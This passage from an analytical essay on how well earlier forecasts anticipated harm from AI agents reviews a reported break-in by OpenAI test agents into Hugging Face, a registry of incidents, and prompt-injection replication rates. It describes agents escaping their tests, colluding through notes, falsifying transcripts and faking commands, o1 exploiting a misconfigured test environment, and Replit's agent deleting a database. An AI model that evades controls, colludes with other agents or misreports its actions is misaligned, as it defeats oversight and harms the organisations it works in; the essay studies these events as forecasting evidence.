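Several statements from before 2025 support her. *Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, written during a 2023 research fellowship, noted that descriptions of catastrophe from misaligned AI often involved large-scale hacking, though usually without much detail. In September 2024 OpenAI disclosed that its o1 model had been given a hacking exercise whose target failed to start, and had used a misconfigured part of the test environment to start the target and reveal the flag. The 95% forecast on Metaculus dates from the following month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)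 also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had previously reported models trying to cheat on tests or evade controls.

Toner's earlier statements are less specific. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) asked a US Senate subcommittee to make developers disclose how they use AI internally and what incidents occur in the real world. Both subjects proved relevant, because the break-in involved an unreleased model and, as she later pointed out, no policy required anyone to report it. But they were two of seven subjects she listed, and she did not predict in the testimony that an AI would break into a company.

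Something that is "a matter of time" could happen next month or in twenty years. Forecasters who gave dates expected the break-in later than it came. On Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated…* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 2028 and only a 25% chance of it happening before January 30, 2027. It happened more than six months before that January date. OpenAI ran the test without its monitors, which also suggests that such an accident was not widely expected, although a company can expect an accident and still fail to prepare for it.

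Toner also wrote that the models were trying to steal the answers, but the agents could already generate them. Someone who knew that an AI might someday hack a company could still misunderstand this case, even after it happened.

Alexander made a stronger claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said this was the first security incident he felt "viscerally". Alexander could not see why anyone who had read the literature on AI risk would be surprised by the "world's most predictable thing". The literature supports Alexander on the kind of harm and its source, but little in it suggests that anyone could have predicted the date.

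IST titled its analysis of the incidents *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, but the evidence it cites is recent. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, which showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. In February 2026 it published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a framework of warning signs. The exercises showed foresight, since weak monitoring contributed to the break-in a year later. Before 2025, IST's published work covered other risks. CyberScoop's *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks* describes a December 2023 report on misuse and compliance failures, and the forecasting exercise of October 2024 concerned nuclear risk.

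Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, published a list of what she had got wrong. She knew from OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but had assumed that a few agents escaped separately. She had also dismissed as possibly garbled the reports that agents were leaving notes for one another, and had thought the agents wanted the answer keys. She was surprised that agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the others, and that they worked on ways to falsify their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

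Her account is more credible than the claims of foresight, because hindsight bias would have made her less likely to report surprise. But some of what surprised her had appeared in earlier warnings. Karnofsky's fictional AIs coordinated in a code that people could hardly read, and Toner and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents might collude through channels that people could not easily observe. No forecast in the table predicted that such cooperation would occur in a company's own test or that it would occur in 2026.

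### How far to trust the ranking

There are only 16 entries. All four wrong dates were too early, but if early and late misses were equally likely, all four would still be early by chance one time in 16. The forecasts also influenced one another. The Auto-GPT question and BlackBerry's poll both date from the excitement of 2023, so their errors may not be independent.

The incidents are not independent either. One contractor's mistakes led to cases at four AI developers. Realised harms make up 24% of the registry's main records, with a 95% interval of 20% to 29% if every record is independent. When Kumar and colleagues resampled by the website that first published each record, the interval was 15% to 38%, about 2.6 times as wide. About 50 independent records would give an interval that wide, but the registry contains 336.

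The choice of forecasts also affects the result. Schneier and Karnofsky are in the table partly because what they wrote resembles what happened, so the table overstates how well people in general anticipated agent harm. The State of AI Report made 45 predictions from 2020 to 2024, none of them about harm by an agent. Adding these to the table would cut the share of entries with the right source from 75% to 20%.

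Missing incidents could affect the conclusion about attackers more than any other. Kumar and colleagues describe their registry, ROGUE-AI, as a selection of public disclosures, not a census. It probably omits some attacks and some accidents, but it would have to omit 52 more attacks than accidents for attackers to have caused as many of the realised harms as accidents did.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

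A warning can look wrong if it leads people to prevent the harm it predicted. Willison could argue that warnings from him and others about prompt injection led developers to train their models to resist it. Some evidence fits this, as some developers seem to have handled the problem much better than others. In the ROGUE-AI replications of incidents that began with untrusted text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of sessions.

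An older or weaker model caused harm in 23 of the 51 replications where the five current models caused none, with no change to the set-up. Models have clearly improved, but nobody has shown that the warnings caused the improvement. Developers also had commercial reasons to make their products harder to trick.

The harm that warnings prevented probably explains part of Willison's error, but not all of it. If warnings had prevented most of the harm, it should still have appeared where nobody acted on them, but few real prompt injection attacks are known, even from 2025.

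Forecasters can allow for their own influence. If *w* is the chance that people act on a warning, then

P(harm) = *w* × P(harm | people act) + (1 − *w*) × P(harm | they do not).

In an invented example, the chance of harm is 80% if people ignore a warning and 10% if they act on it, and they are equally likely to do either, so the forecast should be 45%. Being "very confident" of a breach, as Willison was, therefore makes sense only if people will probably ignore the warning or if acting on it will not help much.

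There is less sign that accidents were prevented. OpenAI did not follow its own monitoring advice in the Hugging Face tests, and Replit changed its set-up only after its agent had deleted a database.

### Which verdicts survive

The criticism of asking only about disasters holds against every objection because it depends on arithmetic rather than on the sample. The criticism of forecasting only what attackers would do also holds, but less strongly. The two catalogues differ on whether attacks or accidents caused more harm, but both contain too many accidents for a forecast about attackers alone to be adequate.

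Reasoning from how a system works is a good way to find possible harms. The claim that it predicts their dates poorly is less certain, because it relies heavily on Willison's forecasts, and prevention may explain some of his misses. The advice to estimate when harm will occur from when a tool comes into wide use is plausible, but it is based on only two forecasts and does not apply to evaluation agents. Extending trends in ability proved useful, but forecasters couldn't test the same method on harm because there were no trends to extend. Stating a probability and a date made it possible to measure a forecast's error, though nothing in the table shows that it reduced the error.

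The software-accident forecast fits ROGUE-AI better than most of the real forecasts do, but it cannot rank above them. To get credit for that fit, it would have needed to be in print in 2023, with the list of accidents already chosen.
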